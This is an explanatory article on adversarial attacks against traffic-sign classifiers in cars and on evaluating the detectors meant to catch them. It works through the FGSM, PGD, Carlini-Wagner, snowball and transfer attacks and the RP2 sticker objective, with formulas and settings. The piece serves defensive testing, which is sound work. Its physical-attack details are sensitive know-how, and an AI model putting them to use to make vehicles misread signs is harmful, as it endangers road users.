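# Adversarial attacks on traffic-sign classifiers and the detectors meant to catch them

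## How a car reads traffic signs and what an attack detector adds

Traffic-sign recognition software finds road signs in images from a car's forward-facing camera and identifies their meaning. It is now ordinary equipment. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found it in at least 13. These systems increasingly rely on deep neural networks, programs that learn to label images from thousands of labelled examples. A well-known weakness of these networks is that changing an image in the right way, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, can make them label it wrongly. For a traffic sign, the change can be as small an expense as a cheap printed sticker.

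An attack detector is a second program that runs alongside the sign classifier and judges whether someone has manipulated the image. On paper, the case for one is fairly strong because a car has little else to check a sign against. Map data can confirm some speed limits, but only the camera can read the sign itself, so lidar and other sensors cannot correct its errors, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023). A detector can miss attacks or raise alarms on clean signs, and whether it is worth fitting depends on these mistakes.

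### From camera frame to reaction

*Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides reading a sign into the usual steps of capturing the image, preprocessing it, finding the sign and classifying it. For *Man vs. Computer* (2012), Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues filmed German roads at 25 frames a second, with each frame 1360 by 1024 pixels. An object detector, which is different from an attack detector, is a network that finds and labels objects in a whole frame. It returns a rectangle around each sign, and the software cuts the rectangle out. A crop may be 15 pixels across for a distant sign and more than 200 for a near one. The classifier accepts only one size, so the software shrinks or stretches every crop to fit, very often to 32 by 32 pixels.

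From here on the sign is a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The first layer of the classifier combines neighbouring values into new numbers that respond to simple features such as edges, the next layer combines those, and so on. These in-between numbers are the activations. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit, so a classifier with 43 kinds of German sign produces 43 logits. A formula by the name of softmax then turns the logits z into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

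p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose there are three classes, and the logits are 5 for "stop", 3 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry". Softmax converts these to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, so the classifier answers "stop" with a softmax confidence of 0.867.

The confidence score is easily mistaken for the probability that the classifier is right. The scores for all the sign classes must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, so the classifier labels even a photograph of a hubcap as some kind of sign. Deliberate changes to a picture can raise the confidence as well as lower it. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024) gave a small network a clean stop sign, which it recognised with 78% confidence. After they altered the picture quite visibly, the network labelled it a speed limit of 45 with 99% confidence.

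After reading a sign, a driver-assistance system shows it on the dashboard, while a more automated car may react by itself. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) tests three mistakes that would matter on the road: reading a speed limit as the lowest one, which would make the car brake; reading a speed limit as the highest one, which would make it speed up; and reading a stop sign as a speed limit. The stop sign was the hardest to get misread, probably because it looks so unlike the others. Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems tend to keep a sign in memory until the car has passed it, so one correct reading on the approach can be enough for the system to register the sign.

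Some systems have no separate sign classifier. One-stage object detectors, such as the YOLO family, find and identify signs in a single pass, so no crop passes from one network to another. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (2026) reports tests of one such detector on road scenes from China, Bangladesh and Germany. An attack detector that examines crops could still work on the rectangles that the object detector returns, but one that uses a sign classifier's activations would need rebuilding. Most published attacks target separate classifiers, according to the 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues. Manufacturers keep their systems closed, so outsiders cannot easily tell how closely a given car's system resembles the research set-up.

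### Manipulated, unusual and misread images

The standard definition of an adversarial example, in the form that Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues give in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021), starts from a clean image x and a classifier f. An adversarial example is an image x′ that meets two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The first condition keeps the change small. The bars stand for a distance between two images, often the largest change to any single colour value, and ε is the perturbation budget. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.03 lets each of the 3,072 values change by up to 3% of the range. The second condition is that the label changes. The clean label should also have been correct, since otherwise a change that corrects a mistake would count. Stickers fit this definition badly because they change few pixels by a large amount. A looser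 definition is more useful for work on roads, in which an adversarial example is an input that someone altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong answer.

In both versions the attack has to succeed, and many attacks fail. When Pavlitska and colleagues altered a US speed limit 30 sign, the MobileNetv2 network still labelled it 30 under the more visible attack, though its confidence fell from 90% to 52%. An attack detector would have been right to flag that image because it had been manipulated, even though the classifier labelled the sign correctly.

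An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the model was trained, whether or not anyone tampered with it. Heavy snow, a broken camera or crossing a national border can produce one. *Architecturing Binarized Neural Networks for Traffic Sign Recognition* (2023) reports that only 23 of the 62 classes in a Belgian dataset match a class in the main German one. A classifier with German classes has no correct answer for the other 39, even without an attack. The literature does not always separate attacks from out-of-distribution inputs. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, treat adversarial attacks as one of five types of out-of-distribution data, along with new classes, noise, severe sensor failures and gradual shifts such as changes in brightness.

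Classifiers also misread signs when nobody is attacking them. The best system in the competition that Stallkamp and colleagues ran was right on 99.46% of 12,630 test images, which leaves about 68 errors. More than 15% of the errors came from one physical right-of-way sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. Reflections and graffiti caused a few more. Graffiti is hard to class as either an attack or an ordinary error, because a person altered the sign but not to fool a network.

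These distinctions decide what counts as a correct alarm. Ferreira and colleagues score each alarm twice, once for spotting the odd input and once for preventing a wrong label. Applied to attacks, their scheme looks like this:

| Image | Classifier's label | Alarm, judged as attack detection | Alarm, judged as protection from a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | Wrong | Correct | Useful |
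| Manipulated | Right | Correct | Needless |
| Clean | Wrong | False alarm | Useful |
| Clean | Right | False alarm | Needless |

Published figures aren't comparable for the two middle rows, because the same attack detector can have quite different miss rates depending on whether the test includes failed attacks.

### Four datasets and one small picture size

Most of the evidence on attack detectors for signs comes from a handful of public image collections.

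| Dataset | What it shows | Classes | Amount | Original size in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | German signs | 43 | 51,840 images | 15×15 to 250×250 |
| LISA | US signs | 47 | 7,855 signs on 6,610 frames | signs 6×6 to 167×168 |
| BTSC | Belgian signs | 62 | 7,095 images | 11×10 to 562×438 |
| CIFAR-10 | Everyday objects | 10 | 60,000 images | 32×32 |

The most important dataset is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp and colleagues took its images from about ten hours of daytime video. Each image shows one sign with a border of about 10% around it, and the training set holds 30 images of every physical sign, according to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page. Images of the same physical sign can look nearly identical, so Stallkamp and colleagues kept them together in either the training or the test data. A new split for tuning an attack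 detector needs the same grouping, or the test set will contain near-copies of the tuning images.

UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* page describes LISA as whole frames from several cameras, some of them in grayscale. Attack researchers rarely use it in that form. Pavlitska and colleagues, for example, used 6,834 images from the 16 most common classes, already at 32 by 32 pixels. The eight networks they compared classified more than 99% of the clean test images correctly, against 96% to 99% on GTSRB. The Belgian collection is small, with 4,575 training and 2,520 test images for its 62 classes, according to *Total Recall* (2018). CIFAR-10 has no road signs. Its ten classes, which Krizhevsky lists in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, include airplanes, trucks, cats and frogs. It is relevant here because researchers often test attack detectors on it, and because its images have the same 32 by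 32 format that sign classifiers commonly use, so one design can run on both CIFAR-10 and sign images with little change. But CIFAR-10's classes look very different from each other, whereas about a third of the images in GTSRB are speed-limit signs, which differ mainly in the digits.

Resizing a crop of 200 by 200 pixels reduces it from 40,000 pixels to 1,024, which removes most of the fine detail. A crop of 15 by 15 has only 225 pixels, so the rest must be filled in by interpolation. Stallkamp and colleagues warn that resizing discards information in large images and can introduce artifacts into very small ones, and every method in their comparison did worst on the smallest signs. An attack detector that searches for odd pixel patterns may well mistake such artifacts for an attack. Resizing can also weaken a physical attack, such as a sticker on a roadside sign, but it doesn't affect the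 digital changes tested by Pavlitska and colleagues, who compute them after resizing.

### Where an attack detector can look

An attack detector checks the input for signs of an attack and leaves the classifier unchanged. Aldahdooh and colleagues reserve the word "defence" for methods that try to get the right label from the classifier despite the attack, for instance by training it on attacked images. In the simplest arrangement, which Ferreira and colleagues tested, an alarm from the detector cancels the classifier's answer.

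Ferreira and colleagues sort existing detection methods by whether they examine the input image, the network's activations, or its outputs. One input method trains a network to reconstruct clean signs and raises an alarm when the reconstruction of a new image differs too much from the original. An activation method can record the range of values that training images produce in some layer, then flag any image whose values fall outside that range. The simplest output method is to distrust an answer with unusually low softmax confidence.

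Such a rule would catch some misreadings of the stop sign from earlier and miss others. Under the less visible attack, a network called ResNet18 labelled the sign a speed limit of 45 with only 31% confidence, down from 90% for the correct label on the clean picture, so a low-confidence alarm would catch the error. The alarm would miss the small network's error because that network was 99% confident in its wrong label.

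The choice also depends on access. An attack detector that reads activations needs the network, while one that examines the input needs only the picture, which may be all that a buyer of a closed recognition unit can get. Methods at all three points usually learn what is normal from the classifier's training data, so they share its gaps. GTSRB contains only daytime drives, so an attack detector trained on it has no examples of signs lit by headlights and might flag them as suspicious.

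### Counting the mistakes

Most attack detectors give each image a suspicion score and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The following example, with invented numbers, applies three thresholds to the same set of scores from one detector, covering 100 clean signs and 100 attacked signs.

| Threshold | Clean signs flagged | Attacked signs flagged | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Precision | Accuracy | MCC |
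|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 30 | 2% | 70% | 94% | 64% | 0.38 |
| Middle | 25 | 75 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Low | 70 | 98 | 70% | 2% | 58% | 64% | 0.38 |

The false alarm rate is the share of clean signs that the attack detector flags. The miss rate is the share of attacked signs that it doesn't flag, and the detection rate, or recall, is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of alarms that are on attacked signs. At the high threshold, 30 of the 32 alarms are correct, so precision is 94%. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on the share of signs that are attacked. Attacks are rare on real roads, so precision would be lower there than on a test set that is half attacks.

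Accuracy, the share of all 200 verdicts that are right, can be misleading. It is 64% both at the high threshold, where the attack detector misses most attacks, and at the low one, where it flags most clean signs. The problem is worse when the groups are unequal in size. Ferreira and colleagues note that when 80% of the images belong to one class, a monitor that never recognises the others can still score 80%.

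They prefer the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (always right). Write TP for attacked signs flagged, FN for attacked signs missed, FP for clean signs flagged and TN for clean signs passed. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

At the high threshold, the numerator is 30 × 98 − 2 × 70 = 2,800 and the denominator is about 7,332, which gives an MCC of 0.38. MCC is zero whenever an attack detector flags the same share of clean and attacked signs, so it can reveal a detector that merely guesses. (If a detector flags everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is usually recorded as 0.) But MCC treats the two kinds of error alike. It is also 0.38 at the low threshold, so, like accuracy, it doesn't distinguish the setting that misses many attacks from the one that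 raises many false alarms.

The ROC curve plots a detector's detection rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sign gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. Joining the three settings in the table with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.81. This is a fair summary of how well the scores separate the two groups, but a car runs at one threshold, and the AUC doesn't give the detection rate or false alarm rate there.

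Readers can tell whether an attack detector errs towards false alarms or missed attacks only if both rates are reported together. The same detector, with its threshold unchanged, can move from the top row of the table to the bottom one if signs from another country or images from another camera all score higher.

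## Making digital test attacks on sign and object images

A measured miss rate depends on the attacked images in the test set, which the tester usually has to make. For a digital attack, the tester runs a program that searches for a change to a clean image's pixel values that makes the classifier mislabel it. Researchers developed the standard programs on handwritten digits and everyday objects, such as those in CIFAR-10. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that they often work on the traffic-sign datasets GTSRB and LISA as well, so the same code can produce test images for both signs and objects.

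### Goal, knowledge and budget

The tester first chooses the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack needs a particular one, such as "speed limit 45" for a stop sign. Untargeted attacks are usually easier, according to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), but many of the errors they cause would hardly matter on the road. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) grades every possible confusion between German signs by how dangerous it is. Under one untargeted attack, the AlexNet network misread about 3,350 of roughly 6,300 GTSRB images, but only 539 of these errors were in the worst grade, which includes reading a limit of 30 as 80.

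In a targeted test, the choice of target class affects the result. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports separate results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class to reach and the hardest. *AGFT* (2026) uses either a random class or the one to which the network assigns the lowest probability. If a test report mentions only a "targeted attack", readers can't tell how the target was chosen.

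The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. With full ("white-box") knowledge, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, how much the output would change if that value rose slightly. An attacker without the network may still be able to send it images and see the outputs. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, call such an attack score-based if the outputs include confidence scores and decision-based if they include only the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the images on a substitute network and hopes that they also fool the real one. People building an attack detector usually have the classifier too, so it is natural for them to start with white-box attacks.

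The perturbation budget needs both a number and a way of measuring distance. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, the two usual measures are

‖δ‖∞ = max |δ_i| and ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δ_i²)

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images. Two changes can have nearly the same L2 distance but very different L-infinity distances. In a 32 by 32 pixel colour image with values from 0 to 1, shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives an L2 distance of 1.73 but an L-infinity distance of 1, the largest possible. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 therefore allows the faint change across the whole image but not the single white pixel.

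Inconsistent units also cause confusion. Some papers write an ε of 8/255 as 8, using the 0 to 255 pixel scale of an ordinary image file. Others apply ε after rescaling the pixel values. If the rescaled values run from −1 to 1, an ε of 0.1 is only 5% of the range.

### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They start with a score that is a plain weighted sum of the inputs, s(x) = Σ w_i x_i. Adding δ to the image changes the score by Σ w_i δ_i. If no δ_i may exceed ε in size, the largest rise comes from moving every input by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative:

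δ_i = ε · sign(w_i), which raises the score by ε · Σ |w_i|

Suppose there are 3,072 inputs, every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255. The worst-case change shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each input's change is randomly positive or negative instead, most of the shifts cancel out, and the typical (root mean square) shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, which is 55 times smaller. If the score measures how far "stop" leads the next class, the attack can overcome any lead below 0.96, while random noise of the same size would rarely overcome a lead of even 0.05.

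This explains how changes too faint to notice can add up to a different label. The worst-case shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. This difference also suggests including clean images with random noise of size ε as a control when testing an attack detector. A detector that flags these as often as the attacked images is probably responding to noise in general.

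A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over a short distance it may behave roughly like one. Let J(x, y) be the loss, a number that is small when the network gives the correct label y a high softmax confidence and large when it doesn't. For a small change,

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ δ_i · ∂J/∂x_i

The gradient values ∂J/∂x_i now play the part of the weights, so the same argument gives the FGSM formula:

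x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The program then clips any value that has left the range from 0 to 1. For a targeted attack, it uses the loss for the desired label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Either way, it computes the gradient only once per image, so attacking a whole test set takes little longer than classifying it.

On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1 on rescaled images, Goodfellow and colleagues made a network misclassify 87% of the images, with an average confidence of 97% in the wrong labels. But the linear approximation is exact only for simple linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which undercuts the original explanation of why the attack works. A single long step can therefore be much less harmful than expected from the gradient at the starting point.

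### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)))

The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves the image back inside the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each pixel value. If a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, its value must stay between 0.47 and 0.53, so a step that would take it to 0.533 stops at 0.53.

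In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start the search from a random point inside the budget, because a search that always starts from the clean image may get stuck. They can also restart the search several times and keep the most damaging result. When they ran 100,000 restarts on each of a few images, the final losses were all close together, and they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The evidence comes from two datasets and is not a proof, and restarts do make some difference. A network they trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits was 93.2% accurate under 40 steps and one start, and 89.3% accurate under 100 steps and 20 starts.

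*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses 20 steps of a quarter of ε each, a random start and three restarts. An image counts as resistant only if every restart fails. The number of steps times the step size limits how far PGD can move a pixel value from its start, so this product is worth checking before trusting a result. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), for example, lists a PGD test with a budget of 0.1 but only five steps of 2/255. Each pixel value can move at most 0.039 from its random start, so most values can't reach the edge of the budget, where the damage is usually greatest.

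In *Evaluating the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classification*, Tadessa, Iyangar and Chowdhury (2025) attacked a 47-class LISA network with ten steps of 0.02, and its accuracy was 4.21% at both ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3. The larger budget probably made no difference because ten such steps can't move a value more than 0.2 from the clean image.

### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and do as much damage as they can within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack reverses this, requiring a wrong label and looking for the smallest change that produces it. In its L2 form, it minimises

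‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f measures how far the image still is from getting the target label t. If Z_i are the logits, then

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ )

In the previous section's example, the logits are 5 for "stop", 3 for "yield" and 1 for "no entry". If the target is "yield", f starts at 5 − 3 = 2 and falls to 0 when the logit for "yield" equals that for "stop". With κ = 0, the attack need not go further, and the image ends up just across the boundary, with a softmax confidence of about 49%. With κ = 5, the attack continues until "yield" leads by 5, which means a confidence of about 99% and usually a larger change. A detector that flags low-confidence images could catch the first image and miss the second, so tests of such a detector should use several values of κ.

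The constant c sets how strongly the attack favors success over keeping the change small. If c is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the attack changes the image more than it needs to. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. They also replace each pixel value with ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w, so the search can vary w freely and still produce a valid image. When testing how best to set up the attack, they ran 20 rounds of search for c with 10,000 steps each, so a single image could take 200,000 steps.

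Some papers use less thorough versions of the Carlini-Wagner attack. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* lists 50 steps and a fixed c for its version, which is therefore unlikely to find the smallest change. *AGFT* runs the Carlini-Wagner objective inside PGD with an L-infinity budget, so its attack doesn't minimize the change.

An image file stores pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so saving an attack image rounds its values and can erase part of a very small change. Carlini and Wagner round their images before counting successes. Testers should do the same, because an attack detector might otherwise learn to recognise fractional pixel values, which no camera image contains.

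| Attack | What the tester sets | Typical change to the image | What it tests that the others do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Budget | Nearly every value moves by exactly ε | Response to the cheapest attack, which fits a large test set |
| PGD | Budget, steps, restarts | Values move by different amounts up to ε | Whether a determined search within a fixed budget gets through |
| Carlini-Wagner | Target and confidence margin κ | As small as the search can make it | How small a successful change the attack detector can notice |

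### Do the usual sign classifiers mislead?

For years, most papers on traffic-sign attacks tested the same two networks, LISA-CNN for US signs and GTSRB-CNN for German ones. Each network came with its own dataset, so it was hard to tell whether a successful attack reflected the design of the network, the dataset or the attack. In December 2024, Pavlitska and colleagues separated these factors by training both networks, a third sign-specific network (CNN-STN) and five general-purpose image networks on both datasets. They ran targeted attacks with full knowledge of each network. The attacks changed selected regions of the sign rather than keeping to an L-infinity budget, in one inconspicuous version and one more visible version.

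One attack aimed to make the networks read a US stop sign as a speed limit of 45. Under the inconspicuous version, the three sign-specific networks gave the wrong label with 80% to 95% confidence, while ResNet18, DenseNet and EfficientNet gave it with only 31% to 47%. Neither version fooled MobileNetv2 or ShuffleNetV2. ResNet18 tied for the best accuracy on clean LISA images, at 99.85%, so lower clean accuracy doesn't explain its resistance.

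The training data mattered too. When the researchers printed the inconspicuously altered stop signs and filmed them, the attack on LISA-CNN succeeded 100% of the time with the version trained on LISA and less than 2% of the time with the version trained on GTSRB. (They printed signs only for the three sign-specific networks.)

So the usual baselines probably make attacks look easier than they are on other networks, but the evidence is thin because the digital comparison covers only two signs per dataset. Some of the networks trained on GTSRB also misclassify the clean sign, which makes their results hard to interpret. Durgule avoids this problem by analysing attacks only on images that the network first classified correctly.

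Pavlitska and colleagues also point out that their measure, the targeted success rate, can be 0 even if the network was wrong every time, because it counts only errors that give the label the attacker wanted. A test on LISA-CNN alone would contain mostly high-confidence errors, so it would show little about how an attack detector handles low-confidence ones.

### Attacks without the network's gradient

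The Snowball attack needs only the classifier's predicted labels and confidence scores. Etim and Szefer (2025), in *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, used image generators to make nine pictures of snowballs and pasted them onto Street View photographs of five US signs. Their program tries different positions and rotations, runs LISA-CNN on each, and keeps the placement that gives a wrong label with the highest confidence. The attack fooled the network in 43 of the 45 combinations of sign and snowball, and both failures were on the yield sign. With every snowball, the network classified the merge sign as a pedestrian crossing with more than 96% confidence, although it had classified the clean picture correctly with 77% confidence.

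The search is slow, taking about 95 minutes per snowball on the stop sign and about 12 minutes on the merge sign. After finding a good spot for the first snowball, the program could search just a quarter of the area for the others, which cut the time on the stop sign to about 13 minutes.

A snowball is plainly visible and exceeds any reasonable L-infinity budget, so this attack tests something that FGSM and PGD leave out. Its success in 43 out of 45 cases is limited evidence, though, because it used one photograph of each sign and a single victim, LISA-CNN, the network design that Pavlitska and colleagues found easiest to attack. The attack also wasn't compared with snowballs placed at random, so it's unclear how much better the search does than any white blob would. Real snow on a sign could look much the same, so an attack detector that flags these pictures may raise frequent false alarms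 in winter.

Transfer attacks need even less access, but their success depends heavily on the substitute network used to make the images. Mądry and colleagues made PGD images on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, and tested them on a second network of the same design trained from different random starting values. The second network classified only 6.6% of them correctly. Against a network trained to resist PGD, the same method left accuracy at 78.1%, close to its 79.4% on clean images.

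It is less clear which networks make the best substitutes. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, an ordinary network correctly classified 71.8% of the PGD images made on a resistant one, so resistant networks seemed to be poor substitutes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which compares 36 network designs, argues the opposite. A tester who needs transfer attacks should try both kinds and count how often each one's images fool the real classifier.

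Transfer attacks are also common in research on signs. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates its physical attacks using fixed models rather than the network under test. It leaves attacks with direct access to that network for future work, so its results may overstate how well the network would resist them.

### Why FGSM alone is weak evidence

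A network can look safe under FGSM and fail badly under PGD with the same budget, so FGSM is not enough as the only test, even though it is quick and every attack library includes it. In the table, the GTSRB and ArTS figures come from *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (ArTS is a collection of Arabic signs), the LISA figures from Tadessa and colleagues, and the CIFAR-10 figures from Mądry and colleagues.

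| Network | Images | ε | Accuracy on clean images | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | GTSRB | 0.03 | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% |
| VGG16 | GTSRB | 0.03 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 56.77% |
| EfficientNetB0 | GTSRB | 0.03 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 55.47% |
| AlexNet | ArTS | 0.03 | 98.55% | 97.39% | 82.11% |
| Small custom network | LISA | 0.10 | 84.93% | 17.26% | 5.19% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
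| Wide ResNet, trained on FGSM images | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |

The perturbation budgets aren't all comparable. Tadessa and colleagues describe their pixel rescaling in two different ways, so it's unclear what share of the original range their ε represents. Within their experiment, PGD at ε = 0.10 reduced accuracy more than FGSM at ε = 0.60, which left it at 7.29%.

The GTSRB rows matter most for anyone testing an attack detector. FGSM lowered AlexNet's accuracy by only 1.33 percentage points, or about 84 images out of 6,300, so nearly all the attacked images were either failed attacks or pictures that AlexNet had misread anyway. Testing a detector on all of them mostly measures whether it notices harmless patterns, while keeping only the successful attacks leaves few images. Even the PGD figures may overstate these networks' robustness, since the attack used ten steps,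 the listed settings mention no restarts, and the ordinary CIFAR-10 network did far worse at nearly the same perturbation budget.

The last row shows a different problem. After training on FGSM images, the network classified new FGSM images better than clean ones, yet PGD fooled it every time. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of images that a network can learn to recognise them. Accuracy that rises under attack is a clear warning sign, and it also appears in *SORA* (2026), where one network trained with FGSM has an accuracy of 57% on clean images, 82% under FGSM and 8% under PGD.

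An attack detector trained on FGSM images could have the same problem. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε, so the detector may learn that regular pattern, which PGD and Carlini-Wagner images don't necessarily have. A high detection rate on FGSM images alone can't rule this out.

Some classifiers also give attackers misleading gradients, a problem called gradient masking. FGSM then steps in a useless direction, so the classifier seems robust. Durgule describes how stronger tests exposed such cases and led to AutoAttack, a standard set of complementary attacks that needs no tuning. An earlier defence, defensive distillation, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner broke it on every image they tried.

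Testing with stronger attacks narrows the gap between measured and worst-case accuracy but doesn't close it, because a failed attack never proves that a better one would fail. A proof is possible in some restricted cases. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) considers attackers who can freely change the pixels in one bounded region. Its defence covers parts of the sign with pairs of masks and checks whether the label stays the same. If every pair gives the correct label, no patch small enough to fit under a mask can change the final answer. Training the network on masked signs raised the share of GTSRB images with this guarantee from 4.8% to 60.0%. Accuracy was 85.7% under the patches the researchers tried, so accuracy against the worst possible patches lies between 60.0% and 85.7%. Tests of attack detectors usually give only the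 upper end of such a range, and attackers who know how the attack detector works can push the real figure lower.

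## Physical attacks on signs: stickers, posters, shadows and light

A physical attack changes a sign, or the light falling on it, before a passing car's camera photographs it. The attacker needs no access to the car's computer, which they normally wouldn't have, but they can't set each pixel exactly, as they could in a digital attack. A physical attack can make a classifier misread a sign, hide a real sign from the system (a hiding attack) or make the system detect a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack).

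### Why a printed digital attack usually fails

If someone prints a PGD image of a stop sign at full size and puts it up beside a road, a camera blurs together any detail smaller than the area one pixel covers. A US stop sign is about 76 centimetres high, so each pixel covers 2.4 centimetres of the sign in a crop 32 pixels high, and about 5 centimetres in a distant crop of 15 pixels. Digital attacks often raise one pixel value and lower the next, and these changes mostly cancel out when they land in the same camera pixel.

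Viewing angle and lighting also interfere with the attack. From the side, the sign looks narrower, and the pattern no longer lines up with the pixel grid for which the program computed it. If the light changes by 20%, a mid-grey value of 0.5 moves by 0.1, more than three times a digital attack's budget of 0.03. The pattern survives because the whole sign changes alike, but the classifier receives an image quite unlike the one on which the attack worked. Camera noise adds small random changes. Printers can't reproduce some screen colours and get others slightly wrong.

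Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add two more limits. An attacker at the roadside can't alter the trees and sky behind the sign, whereas digital attacks usually spread their changes over the whole image. The change must also be large enough for a camera to register. Physical attackers therefore usually make large, visible changes and disguise them as something people ignore, such as graffiti, fading or advertising.

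### The RP2 objective, term by term

The attack that Eykholt and colleagues designed, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), builds these obstacles into the search. The 2023 survey by Pavlitska and colleagues treats it as the seminal work on real-world attacks against sign classifiers. The program looks for the change δ that minimises

λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*) ]

M is the mask, a grid the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the attacker may change the sign and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying δ by M removes any change to the background. The mask also sets the outline of the stickers, which the researchers shaped to resemble graffiti. Its position matters because some parts of a sign affect the classifier's output more than others. The first term, λ‖M·δ‖ₚ, penalises large changes, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike a perturbation budget, this term sets no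 fixed limit on the size of the changes.

NPS is the non-printability score. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies together that colour's distances from all the colours a printer can produce, then adds up the results:

NPS = Σ over colours p̂ in the pattern of ( Π over printable colours p′ of |p̂ − p′| )

Suppose a printer could produce only the grey shades 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pattern colour's score is the product of its distances from these shades. A colour of 0.5 matches one of them exactly, so it scores 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 = 0, while a colour of 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024. Minimising the score pushes the pattern towards printable colours.

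The last term makes the attack work from more than one viewpoint. Here f is the classifier, y* is the label the attacker wants, and J is the loss for that label, as in a targeted FGSM attack. The images xᵢ include photographs of the sign from various distances and angles and in different light, as well as artificial variations in crop and brightness. Tᵢ fits the pattern to each image, so that the pattern turns with the sign. E is the average over these images.

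In a hypothetical example, pattern A has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead and 3.0 from the side, while pattern B has a loss of 0.6 from both. An attack computed only on the frontal photograph would select A, but RP2 would select B because its average loss is 0.6 rather than 1.55. Researchers call this kind of averaging expectation over transformation (EOT), and most later physical attacks on signs use some form of it. It does not guarantee that an attack will work from views left out of the average.

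For the laboratory tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the altered sign the target label and classified a clean sign correctly from the same position. For the road tests, they drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour with a smartphone camera on the car and checked every tenth frame.

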